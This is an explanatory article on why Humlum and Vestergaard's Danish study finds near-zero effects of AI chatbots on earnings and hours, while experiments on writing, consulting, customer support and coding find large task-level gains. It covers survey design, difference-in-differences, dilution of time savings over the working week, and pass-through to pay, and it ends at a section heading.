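# Anders Humlum's near-zero labor-market effects and the large productivity gains found in experiments with AI chatbots

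## What the Danish study measured and found

AI chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are programs that answer written requests with text or computer code. Since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, economists have used two main methods to study how chatbots affect work. In experiments, researchers give a chatbot to some workers but not others and compare how fast and how well each group completes particular tasks. In observational studies, researchers track the pay and hours of workers who took up chatbots in their ordinary jobs.

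In May 2025, the economists Anders Humlum, of the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, and Emilie Vestergaard, of the University of Copenhagen, published *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an observational study of about 25,000 Danish workers. It found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours. Experiments and case studies, by contrast, had found productivity gains of 15 to 50 percent, according to the paper (Humlum and Vestergaard 2025). The revised version of March 2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026), adds six months of pay data and changes some of the methods, so its figures differ.

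Experiments with AI chatbots found productivity gains of 15 to 50 percent on the tasks tested. The May 2025 version of the Danish study found that users saved an average of 2.8 percent of their working hours, and Danish pay records showed no visible change in pay. In an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Why AI Isn’t Boosting the Economy* (2025), Humlum said the contrast with the experiments had surprised him. He said that gains in ordinary jobs are much smaller than in experiments, and that pass-through, the share of a productivity gain that reaches the worker as higher pay, is weak.

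The Danish study's null result on pay is compatible with the output gains found in experiments, because the experiments measured output on tasks the researchers chose, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard measured earnings and hours over a whole job. An accountant who drafts letters in half the time, but spends only a tenth of her week on them, saves 5 percent of her hours, and her salary may not change. The Danish study also could not test whether firms produced more, since its data on firms' finances stopped in 2022.

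### The surveys and the pay records

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations: software developers, IT support staff, marketing and HR professionals, journalists, lawyers and other legal staff, accountants, financial advisors, customer support agents, office clerks and teachers. They chose occupations with at least one task that a chatbot can speed up, a clear definition in the official job codes and enough workers for statistical analysis. Any effect of chatbots on pay should have appeared in these occupations first.

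Statistics Denmark sent the invitations through the digital mailbox that every Dane has for official post. Each of the two rounds, in November and December of 2023 and 2024, went to 115,000 workers. The researchers first drew workplaces at random within each occupation and then invited all the relevant workers there, to study workplaces as well as individuals. About 25,000 workers from 7,000 workplaces gave complete answers in each round, a little over a fifth of those invited. To check whether respondents were unusual, the researchers compared them with the population on age, gender, experience, earnings and wealth. They also randomly varied the incentives for taking part, to test whether reluctant participants differed from willing ones. They found no serious imbalance in either check.

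The survey answers show who uses a chatbot, how often, and what the employer thinks of it, none of which is in the pay records. Denmark's tax authorities have recorded earnings, hours, occupation and industry monthly for every job in the country since 2008, and these records are more reliable than survey answers on the same subjects. The survey invitations went to people already identified in these registers, so the researchers could match every respondent to years of pay history from before chatbots existed.

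Denmark is also a good place to study the question because employers can hire and fire at low cost and most of the surveyed workers negotiate pay with their employers every year, so their pay could change regularly. Some workers, most notably teachers, are exceptions because their pay depends on collective agreements.

### How the comparison works

In the May 2025 version, adopters, meaning workers who had ever used an AI chatbot for work, earned about 7 percent more than non-adopters of the same occupation, age, gender and experience. The registers show the same gap before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so it arose because better-paid workers were more likely to adopt chatbots, not because chatbots raised their pay.

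Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used difference-in-differences, a comparison of how outcomes changed for adopters and for non-adopters after a given date, here the launch of ChatGPT:

effect = (adopters' pay after − adopters' pay before) − (non-adopters' pay after − non-adopters' pay before)

If adopters earned 7 percent more than non-adopters before the launch and still earn 7 percent more after it, the estimated effect is zero. The method removes any fixed differences between the groups, such as talent or ambition, without measuring them. It assumes that without chatbots, the pay of both groups would have changed in the same way.

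The March 2026 version applies the idea month by month. In simplified notation, the equation is

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜXᵢ + βₜAᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is an outcome such as the earnings of worker i in month t, and αᵢ is that worker's constant level. Xᵢ stands for occupation, age, gender and experience, whose influence λₜ may vary from month to month. Aᵢ equals 1 for adopters and 0 for everyone else, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. The main estimate is βₜ, the gap between adopters and non-adopters in month t relative to the gap in November 2022. Estimates for the months before the launch test the comparison, because the chatbot could not yet have affected pay.

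Economists had a similar argument about computers. In 1993 Alan Krueger reported that workers who used computers in the 1980s earned more than similar workers who did not. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke criticized that interpretation in a 1997 paper subtitled "Have Pencils Changed the Wage Structure Too?" Humlum and Vestergaard draw the parallel with chatbots. Chatbot users also earn considerably more than non-users, but the gap disappears once the comparison accounts for how the two groups already differed.

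### Results in the two versions

Both versions of the study report effects on earnings close to zero, but they differ in how large an effect they can rule out. In the table, an effect is "ruled out" if it falls outside the estimate's confidence interval, the range of effect sizes consistent with the data.

| | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Pay data run to | June 2024 | December 2024 |
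| Earnings lead of adopters, already present before ChatGPT | About 7% | About 9% with employer encouragement, 4% without |
| Average effect on workers' earnings ruled out | Above 1% | Above 2% |
| The same, estimated month by month | Above 2% | Above 3% |
| Effect at workplaces ruled out | Above 1% of hours or wage bill, for a workplace with a 20-point higher share of adopters | Above 2% of total hours, at encouraged workplaces |
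| Effect within single occupations | None significant; generally rules out more than 6% | None significant; wide margins |
| Reported no effect of chatbots on own earnings | 97% of workers | 97.7% of adopters |

In both versions, the researchers examined hourly wages, hours and employment separately and found no change in any of them. The flat earnings therefore do not appear to result from higher hourly wages offset by shorter hours. The researchers also found no change among daily users, workers who had started within a year of ChatGPT's launch, or those who reported saving more than an hour a day.

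The margin grew from 1 to 2 percent because the estimates became less precise, which is not evidence that an effect was emerging. The March 2026 version estimates a separate effect for each year, and its main earnings analysis compares adopters only with non-adopters whose employers do not encourage chatbot use. Both choices leave fewer observations for each estimate, which probably explains much of the lost precision.

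If the average time saving of 2.8 percent had been fully passed on to workers as higher earnings, the increase would have been detectable in the May 2025 estimate and the averaged March 2026 estimate, but not in the month-by-month March 2026 estimate, which has a margin of 3 percent. The study therefore rules out full pass-through of the time savings to earnings on average, but a rise of half a percent or one percent could have gone undetected.

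Another reason for caution about the tighter margins is that the averaged estimates subtract a separate trend for adopters, whose earnings were already growing slightly faster before chatbots arrived. This removes a false effect, but it can also remove part of a true effect that builds up slowly. The researchers acknowledge this problem in their results on occupational switching, where adopters' shift into new occupations amounts to about 4 percent of a full-time job by December 2024 in the monthly estimates and only 1.3 percent in the averaged ones. The 3 percent margin is therefore safer to quote for a gradual effect on pay.

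Effects on single occupations are much harder to judge because pay changes vary widely even among similar workers, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points by December 2024, and each occupation's sample is small. A margin of 6 percent is informative for marketing professionals and software developers whose employers encouraged chatbot use, since they reported time savings of about 7 percent. In most of the other occupations, the effect would have been too small to detect even if all the time saved had turned into higher pay.

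The March 2026 version compares workplaces where, according to workers, the employer actively encourages chatbot use with other workplaces. About 43 percent of employers did so. These workplaces should have hired less or dismissed more if chatbots replaced labor, and might have grown if chatbots made workers more valuable. Total hours, wage bills, and rates of job creation and destruction changed as they did elsewhere. An unchanged total can hide movements in opposite directions. For instance, in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) model adoption as a firm-wide productivity effect combined with changes in the tasks of particular kinds of worker. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for shifts in who was hired and who left, and found none.

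The estimates are similar in the two versions, and the pay result hardly changed, but the authors interpreted them differently. In May 2025 they wrote that their findings "challenge narratives of imminent labor market transformation". In March 2026 they stressed that workplaces were reorganizing tasks while pay and hours stayed flat, and argued that the flat figures don't prove that nothing is happening.

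### What the comparison can miss

The study did not assign chatbots to workers at random, so those who adopted them may have had better or worse prospects after 2022 for unrelated reasons, which would distort the estimate. Similar pay trends before the launch make this less likely but do not rule it out. The researchers also compared workers using only the differences in adoption that come from employers' policies. In the May 2025 version, employers' encouragement raised adoption by 36 percentage points among otherwise similar workers, but encouraged workers' pay developed no differently. An employer's policy depends less on any one employee's career than that employee's own choice does, although employers do not set policies at random either.

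More seriously, the method only detects differences between adopters and non-adopters. If chatbots lowered pay by 3 percent for everyone in customer support, the estimated effect would be zero. Economists call this the "missing intercept" problem.

Humlum and Vestergaard argue that chatbots had little effect on workers who didn't adopt them. Non-adopters at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use fared about as well as non-adopters elsewhere, so there is no sign of spillovers between colleagues. The 11 occupations together kept a stable share of about 20 percent of all hours and earnings in Denmark. In Humlum and Vestergaard's model of the labor market, adopters affect other workers only through changes in the adopters' own pay or employment. Neither changed, so the effect on everyone else should be negligible too. In addition, 99.5 percent of non-adopters said that chatbots had not affected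 their earnings.

These replies are convincing for spillovers that start with adoption, but weaker for anticipation. A firm that stops hiring because its managers expect AI to do the work next year may not have adopted anything yet, and the authors concede that such behavior would push their estimates toward zero. The survey cannot correct for this, because it reached only people who already had jobs in the 11 occupations and so missed graduates whom no firm hired.

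### Young workers

Anticipation matters most in the dispute over early-career jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyzed American payroll records up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Early-career employment has also fallen in several of the Danish occupations, but the March 2026 version of the Danish study finds no larger fall at workplaces where employers encouraged chatbot use. The estimate rules out a change of more than a third of a percentage point in young workers' share of employment. By the study's calculation, encouragement could explain at most 0.14 points of an overall decline of about 0.6 points.

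Both findings can be true, because the American study sorts jobs by what AI could do in them, while the Danish study sorts workplaces by whether employers promote it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their figures descriptive rather than causal, and the American gap shrinks when they account for education. They also warn that comparisons between firms that adopt AI and firms that don't suffer from poor measurement and from anticipation. The Danish result is good evidence against the claim that employers who embraced chatbots by 2024 were the ones cutting entry-level jobs, but it cannot show that AI played no part in the decline.

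### After 2024

The Danish pay data end in December 2024, and the surveys asked about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which mostly answered questions and drafted text on request. The study does not estimate the effect of today's agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Firms were also still early in adopting AI. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) reports that the share of surveyed Danish firms using AI rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 43 percent in 2025.

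Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, economists at Denmark's central bank, followed firms that first used AI in 2023. They estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022, then measured how far its employment later departed from that trend. Relative to firms without AI, adopters' employment had fallen about 6 percent behind after two years and about 11 percent by late 2025. The whole gap came from reduced hiring at firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees, and the fall was sharper among young university graduates.

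This seems to conflict with the finding that workplaces that encouraged AI use kept their staffing unchanged, since the gap began to open in 2023, within the period that Humlum and Vestergaard cover. Different definitions may explain part of the conflict. The central bank's economists used firms' own reports of AI use and isolated the earliest adopters, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard used workers' reports of encouragement in late 2024, when such encouragement was already common. Neither comparison is an experiment, and the bank's economists say that a firm's overall strategy probably shapes both its use of AI and its hiring.

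Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) quoted Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, as saying that the expected transformation "has begun in Denmark". But the bank found no clear effect on total employment, and Krogstrup suggested that the workers these firms would have hired had found jobs elsewhere. Wages at the adopting firms had still not responded by late 2025, which is consistent with the older study.

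## The writing and consulting experiments: large gains on selected tasks

Economists often cite two experiments from the first half of 2023, one on professional writing and one on management consulting, as evidence that chatbots make office workers much more productive. Both found gains many times larger than the time savings Danish users reported to Humlum and Vestergaard.

### Professional writing

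Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, managers and human resources staff through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each completed two assignments of 20 to 30 minutes that resembled work in their own occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Everyone did the first unaided. For the second, a randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Participants earned $10 plus up to $14 more depending on quality, and three experienced professionals graded each text without knowing which group it came from.

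Participants without access to the chatbot took 27 minutes on average for the second assignment. Those with access took 11 minutes less, or about 40 percent, and the quality of their texts rose by 18 percent, or 0.45 standard deviations. These figures probably understate the effect of using the chatbot, because a fifth of the people offered it did not use it, while 10 to 20 percent of the control group did.

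Most of the gain came from letting ChatGPT write the text. A third of the participants with access said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Those who edited were active for only about three minutes after pasting in the text, and the graders gave their work no higher marks than raw ChatGPT output.

This way of working requires instructions that contain everything the writer needs to know. Noy and Zhang acknowledge that their assignments called for clear, fairly generic prose and did not depend on precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. The bonuses also rewarded fast, polished work more directly than a salary does. Noy and Zhang expected productivity effects to be somewhat smaller in the real economy than in their experiment.

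In a follow-up survey two weeks after the experiment, 34 percent of the people who had been offered ChatGPT said they had used it in their own jobs in the past week, compared with 18 percent of the control group. But users rated its usefulness at 3.66 out of 5, down from 4.4 in the experiment. About a third of the non-users said it was no help in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

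### Management consulting

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) worked with Boston Consulting Group to test 758 of its consultants, about 7 percent of those who do not manage others. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on writing prompts. The paper appeared in a journal in 2026, but the experiment used the April 2023 version of GPT-4.

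About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a niche market. Their 18 tasks included brainstorming ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more tasks and worked 25.1 percent faster than those without it. They reached the last task after 61 to 65 minutes on average, compared with 84 minutes for those without GPT-4, and graders scored their answers about 32 percent higher.

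The other half received a case based on the firm's job interviews. They had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5 percent of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 percent of those with GPT-4 and 60 percent of those with GPT-4 and the course. Although AI users were less often correct, they finished sooner and wrote recommendations that graders found more coherent.

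Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this pattern a "jagged technological frontier," meaning that AI may help with one task and do harm on another that seems equally hard to a person. Neither half of the experiment estimates the effect on a consultant's whole job. The researchers confirmed beforehand that GPT-4 could answer the shoe tasks well from simple prompts, and they designed the brand case so that GPT-4 would fail without close guidance. The effect over a normal week would depend on how much of each kind of work the week contains and on whether consultants can tell the two kinds apart.

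### Experiments with newer models

Later experiments have also found large gains on self-contained tasks. In late 2025, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues gave 1,174 Argentine adults an email from a fictional boss about a business problem (*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 2026). Participants had to study several documents, work out the cause and reply with a solution. Access to an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated participants and by 0.83 among the more educated. The task again required no knowledge of a particular firm.

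In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work either without AI or with one of 13 models of different ages. Tasks took about 8 percent less time with a model released one year later than with the older one. Participants received a fixed payment for each acceptable task, so working faster raised their base earnings per minute. Access to AI raised these earnings by 81 percent.

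The gains depended heavily on the kind of work. With quality bonuses included, AI added $1.58 a minute on writing and analysis. On tasks that required several steps in other software, such as building a project schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it, AI added only $0.34, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants had a text chatbot with limited access to other tools, so Merali warns that the design may understate what current models can do on these tasks. He found that newer models produced better work on their own, but that people using them did not submit better work.

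Evidence on agents is scarcer. According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, a May 2026 paper, the productivity studies it reviews all examined tools that complete code or hold a conversation. The studies' results can therefore be fairly compared with the Danish surveys, but they are a weaker guide to agents.

### Do the experiments study unusual occupations?

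In the May 2025 version, Humlum and Vestergaard's first explanation for the difference is that experiments concentrate on the occupations and tasks where chatbots help most. Their survey supports this. Reported time savings were largest in the occupations that experiments had covered, such as marketing, software development and customer support, and about half as large among teachers, accountants and financial advisors.

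The table shows savings for users at encouraged workplaces in six occupations, then for all users with and without encouragement. All figures come from the May 2025 version.

| Users | Time saved on a day of use | Share of workdays with use | Covariance term | Share of all working hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing professionals, encouraged | 10.9% | 51.5% | 1.2 points | 6.8% |
| Software developers, encouraged | 9.3% | 56.7% | 1.2 points | 6.5% |
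| Customer support agents, encouraged | 6.6% | 43.9% | 1.0 point | 3.9% |
| Accountants, encouraged | 5.5% | 28.2% | 0.6 points | 2.2% |
| Financial advisors, encouraged | 5.3% | 28.8% | 0.7 points | 2.2% |
| Teachers, encouraged | 4.9% | 14.0% | 0.3 points | 1.0% |
| All encouraged users | 7.0% | 36.9% | 1.0 point | 3.6% |
| All other users | 5.7% | 22.7% | 0.9 points | 2.2% |

The choice of occupations doesn't explain the whole difference. Marketers and developers report savings of only about 7 percent, even with encouragement, while the writing experiment, which included marketers, found a saving of 40 percent. Moving from the average Danish user, at 2.8 percent, to an encouraged marketer, at 6.8 percent, closes only about a tenth of the gap to 40 percent.

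The choice of tasks within an occupation matters more. In a 2023 experiment, Sida Peng and colleagues asked software developers to write a very basic web server that passed a set of automatic tests. Those with an AI coding assistant finished 56 percent faster. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) consider this task unrepresentative of most software work and probably similar to much of the material AI models train on.

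The two methods also measure different groups. Experiments usually average over everyone offered a chatbot, including people with little use for it. The Danish figures cover only workers who chose to use one, who probably expected to benefit. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that this makes their low figures even more striking.

### From a single task to a working week

Much of the remaining difference is dilution of gains on single tasks over the whole week, and the survey measures part of it directly. For each group of users,

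share of hours saved = (average saving on a day of use × average share of days with use) + covariance

For encouraged users, 7.0 percent times 36.9 percent is 2.6 percent. Adding the covariance term of 1.0 percentage point gives 3.6 percent. For other users the same calculation gives 2.2 percent, and the average over all users is 2.8 percent.

The covariance term is positive because people who use chatbots more often also tend to save more time on each day of use. Suppose one worker uses a chatbot every day and saves 10 percent of her time, while another uses it one day in ten and saves 2 percent on those days. Their average saving on a day of use is 6 percent and their average frequency of use is 55 percent, which multiply to 3.3 percent. But the first worker saves 10 percent of all her hours and the second saves 0.2 percent, so their actual average saving is 5.1 percent, and the covariance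 term is the difference of 1.8 percentage points.

Occupations differ more in how often workers use chatbots than in how much time they save on each day of use. Among workers whose employers encourage chatbot use, marketers save about twice as much time as teachers on a day of use, and they use chatbots on almost four times as many days. Encouraged users save more time per day of use and use chatbots more often than other users, which may reflect their employers' support, the kind of workplace that offers it, or both.

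Infrequent use explains only part of the difference. If encouraged users had used chatbots every workday and saved as much time per day of use, they would have saved 7.0 percent of their hours, or about 34 minutes in an eight-hour day. Even on days when they used a chatbot, adopters spent only 5 to 6 percent of their working time actively using it.

A large time saving on certain tasks can amount to only a small share of the working week. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a time saving of 37 percent from the writing experiment, slightly below the 40 percent in the published paper. If a chatbot saves 37 percent of the time on tasks that normally fill 8 percent of the week, the worker saves 3 percent of her hours. In a 40-hour week, she would save about 70 minutes on a little over three hours of suitable work. The 8 percent is an assumption chosen to produce the 3 percent, because the survey did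 not measure how much of each job a chatbot could speed up.

The survey results hint that gains on the tasks themselves were large. Adopters reported saving 2.8 percent of their total working hours, more than the 2.2 percent they spent using chatbots. Participants in the writing experiment also saved more time than they spent getting a draft from ChatGPT.

Dilution does not explain why workers used chatbots for so little of the week. Much of their work may have been unsuitable for chatbots, as non-users in the writing experiment's follow-up reported about their own jobs. Workers may also have overlooked tasks where a chatbot would have helped. Larger time savings depend mainly on better tools if the work was unsuitable, and on training and habit if workers overlooked suitable tasks. The survey cannot separate these two explanations.

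### Can workers judge how much time they save?

The Danish users estimated their own time savings, and the survey recorded these estimates coarsely. Respondents chose between savings of up to 15 minutes a day, 15 to 60 minutes, and more than an hour, which Humlum and Vestergaard counted as 7.5, 37.5 and 90 minutes. They also assigned a fixed value to each frequency of use, so someone who reported weekly use was counted as using a chatbot one day in five, even if she used it on three of the five.

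This coding could push the average up or down, but probably not by enough to hide a gain of 40 percent. Encouraged users saved 7.0 percent of their time on days when they used chatbots, and that figure does not depend on how the researchers coded frequency. It would at most double if everyone in the two lower brackets had saved the maximum for their bracket. Only very large savings in the open-ended top bracket could raise it much further. Time savings also don't measure improvements in the quality of work, which nearly half of users reported.

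A more serious problem is that users have to imagine how long the work would have taken without a chatbot. Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested how well people can do this. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading tools in early 2025.

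Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. Outside experts had also predicted time savings, with economists expecting 39 percent and machine learning specialists 38 percent.

The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual time was about 0.6, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged the difference AI made. Screen recordings showed that when using AI, they spent less time writing code and searching for information, but more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions.

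The slowdown does not carry over to Danish office workers. The developers knew their projects unusually well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues found evidence that both conditions contributed to the slowdown, and they thought AI might well speed up work on small or unfamiliar projects. The 40-point error does not carry over either, since it concerns time on particular coding tasks rather than a share of all working hours. But it shows that experienced professionals can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, which weakens any estimate based only on users' impressions.

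The slowdown is also out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval: 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new recruits took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many tasks where developers expected AI to help most.

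Self-reported gains are still open to doubt, even though the tools have improved. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. They put the increase in the value of their work lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR suggests that people use AI for extra tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing, so they overstate their gains if they count all the time those tasks would have taken by hand. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

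If Danish users overstated their savings in the same way, the gap between the survey and the experiments would be larger, since a true saving of 1 percent is further from 40 percent than the reported 2.8 percent. The flat pay figures would also be easier to explain, because employers would have less of a gain to pass on. If true savings were 1 percent or less, even the May 2025 pay estimate could not show whether employers had passed on all of the gain or none of it.

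Humlum and Vestergaard accept that users may overstate their time savings, but they doubt that this fully explains the reported savings, because the same workers' answers about their earnings closely matched the pay records. That match is only modest reassurance, since workers can check their pay on a payslip but have no record of how long a task would have taken without a chatbot.

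## The customer support study: higher productivity without higher pay

The writing and consulting experiments used invented assignments that took a few hours at most. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed customer support agents through months of real work with an AI assistant. They found a large gain in output but had no data on pay, so the evidence on whether such gains raise workers' pay has to come from Denmark.

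### An assistant in every conversation

The data cover 5,172 agents who solved customers' technical problems by chat. They worked for a Fortune 500 company that sells business software, or for its subcontractors. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an older model than the one behind the first ChatGPT. It followed each conversation as it happened and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore.

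The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet. The May 2025 version of the Danish study lists the customer support study among the randomized trials, but the customer support study's main estimates rely on the gradual rollout rather than random assignment. If managers tended to give the assistant first to agents who were about to improve anyway, those estimates would be too high.

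Access to the assistant raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15 percent on average. Agents finished each chat faster, handled more chats per hour (partly by running several at once), and resolved a slightly larger share of them. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30 percent more issues per hour with it. Agents with two months of experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months who didn't. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little.

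Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the assistant spread the habits of the best agents to the others. Less skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones, and agents kept some of their gains during outages, when the assistant made no suggestions. The gains were largest on moderately rare problems, where a typical agent had little experience but the system had enough training data.

### Why Danish agents reported smaller gains

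In the May 2025 version of the Danish study, customer support workers who used chatbots reported saving 3.9 percent of their working hours if their employer encouraged it and 2.0 percent otherwise. The March 2026 version gives a single figure of 3.0 percent for all users in the occupation.

To compare the 15 percent with these figures, we have to convert it to time saved. An agent who resolves 15 percent more issues per hour spends about 13 percent less time on each (1 − 1/1.15 = 0.13). The encouraged Danish workers therefore saved a little under a third as much time as the agents who had the assistant.

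Infrequent use again explains only part of the gap. The assistant was present in every chat, whereas even encouraged support workers in Denmark used a chatbot on fewer than half of their workdays. But in the May 2025 version, they saved only 6.6 percent of their time on the days they used one, so even if they had used it every day and saved time at the same rate, they would have saved only about half of 13 percent.

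The kind of tool probably explains much of the remaining difference. About 80 percent of Danish adopters used ChatGPT, according to the March 2026 version. A support worker with a general chatbot has to describe the customer's problem, wait for an answer and bring it back into the conversation. The assistant in the customer support study already had access to the conversation and drew on training data about the problems agents faced. Many non-users in the writing experiment's follow-up survey had complained that ChatGPT lacked this kind of knowledge. The larger gains cannot be due to a better model, since the assistant used GPT-3, which was older than the models Danish workers used in 2024.

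Differences in the workers studied and in how productivity was measured may also explain some of the gap. The assistant improved the English of international agents, which would matter less to Danes serving customers in Danish. A survey question about time saved may miss gains from handling several chats at once or resolving more of them.

Other workplaces that build a tool into the job may not get similar results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI improved interactions with customers but not the resolution of their problems, and that it disrupted the work of the best agents. The paper notes that the earlier study covered technical support for businesses, where conversations are relatively long and complex.

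### Turnover fell, but nobody measured pay

Fewer agents quit after the software company introduced the assistant, and the drop was among newer workers. Customers were more polite and asked less often to speak to a supervisor. This suggests that the job became more pleasant, although agents could also have stayed because of higher pay.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not check whether the productivity gains raised pay, because their data did not include wages. The data also did not cover total demand for labor or the skills of newly hired agents. They warn that in the longer run a company might hire more novices, or develop systems that replace agents. It is unfortunate that the pay data are missing, because a company that counts resolved issues can see directly how much more each agent produces, and few workplaces would offer a better test of whether productivity gains lead to raises.

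Danish customer support workers noticed very little effect on their pay. In the March 2026 version, encouraged users estimated that chatbots had raised their earnings by 0.38 percent on average, while other users estimated 0.02 percent. About 95 percent of the encouraged users reported no effect at all.

### Where the pass-through estimate comes from

The May 2025 version puts pass-through at 3 to 7 percent. This estimate does not come from the pay records. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether chatbots had affected their earnings and, if so, by how much. They then related the answers to the time savings that the same workers reported, comparing workers within the same occupation:

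perceived effect on earnings = constant + pass-through × time savings

They fitted this line separately for workers with and without employer encouragement. The slope was about 0.07 with encouragement and 0.03 without. On these estimates, a worker who saves 10 percent of her hours would report an earnings effect 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points larger than one who saves none.

The averages give similar figures. Encouraged users saved 3.6 percent of their hours and thought their earnings were 0.2 percent higher, so the perceived earnings gain was about 6 percent of the time saved. Other users saved 2.2 percent of their hours and reported a 0.04 percent gain in earnings, or about 2 percent of the time saved.

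The March 2026 version no longer gives a pass-through rate. Its appendix on perceived effects reports only averages, which are 0.19 percent for encouraged adopters and 0.05 percent for the others.

The pass-through estimate of 3 to 7 percent is fragile. Only about 340 of the 14,790 adopters in the March 2026 version reported any effect on their earnings, and the slope depends on their answers. They chose between broad brackets, and the researchers counted "0–5%" as 2.5 percent. Random errors in the reported time savings would flatten the slope and make pass-through look too low. Workers who are enthusiastic about chatbots may overstate both their time savings and the effect on their pay, which would make pass-through look too high.

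Workers may also fail to recognize an effect. Someone who got a raise of 3.5 percent instead of 3 percent because she had become more productive would have no way of knowing that a chatbot caused the difference.

### Can the pay records detect ordinary pass-through?

Humlum and Vestergaard compare their estimate with earlier research on how pay responds to changes in productivity. Using Swedish data, Neele Balke and Thibaut Lamadon found that 26 percent of a change in an individual worker's productivity passed through to pay, compared with 10 percent of a firm-wide change. David Card and co-authors reported a range of 5 to 15 percent for firm-wide changes. The 7 percent for encouraged workers is therefore fairly normal for a gain that comes from the employer. The 3 percent for other workers looks low, particularly if their gains count as individual ones.

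The table applies these rates to the average time saving of 2.8 percent from the May 2025 version, on the assumption that productivity rises by the same percentage. The last two columns use the margins of the averaged pay estimates, which are 1 percent in the May 2025 version and 2 percent in the March 2026 version.

| Pass-through | Implied rise in pay | Ruled out in May 2025? | Ruled out in March 2026? |
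|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (full) | 2.8% | Yes | Yes |
| 26% (individual workers, Sweden) | 0.7% | No | No |
| 10% (firms, Sweden) | 0.3% | No | No |
| 7% (encouraged workers, survey) | 0.2% | No | No |
| 3% (other workers, survey) | 0.1% | No | No |

The May 2025 margin rules out pass-through rates above about 36 percent (1 divided by 2.8), while the March 2026 margin rules out only rates above about 71 percent. The pay records therefore cannot distinguish ordinary pass-through from none, even for encouraged marketing professionals, who saved the most time. A pass-through rate of 26 percent would raise their pay by 1.8 percent, well within the 6 percent margin for single occupations.

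A larger survey would help only up to a point. Margins of error shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a rise of 0.3 percent would take more than ten times as many respondents, or well over half of the roughly 425,000 people who worked in the 11 occupations in Denmark in October 2022.

Humlum and Vestergaard concede part of this in a footnote to the May 2025 version. They write that they lack the statistical power to detect such rates in the pay records, and they advise caution about the precise figures. In the main text, however, they attribute the flat earnings partly to "genuinely weak" pass-through, for which their only evidence is the survey. A saving of 2.8 percent passed on at the usual rates would also leave pay looking flat, so unusually weak pass-through is not needed to explain the result.

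One American study did find higher pay: in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) estimated that weekly earnings rose by about $89, in 2010 prices, in occupations highly exposed to language models, with almost no change in unemployment. They measured exposure by the tasks people use Anthropic's Claude for, not by whether the workers in their data used AI. In April 2024, the survey they used also changed how it caps very high earnings, which could have raised measured pay in well-paid occupations regardless of AI.

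### Why employers might not pass on the gains

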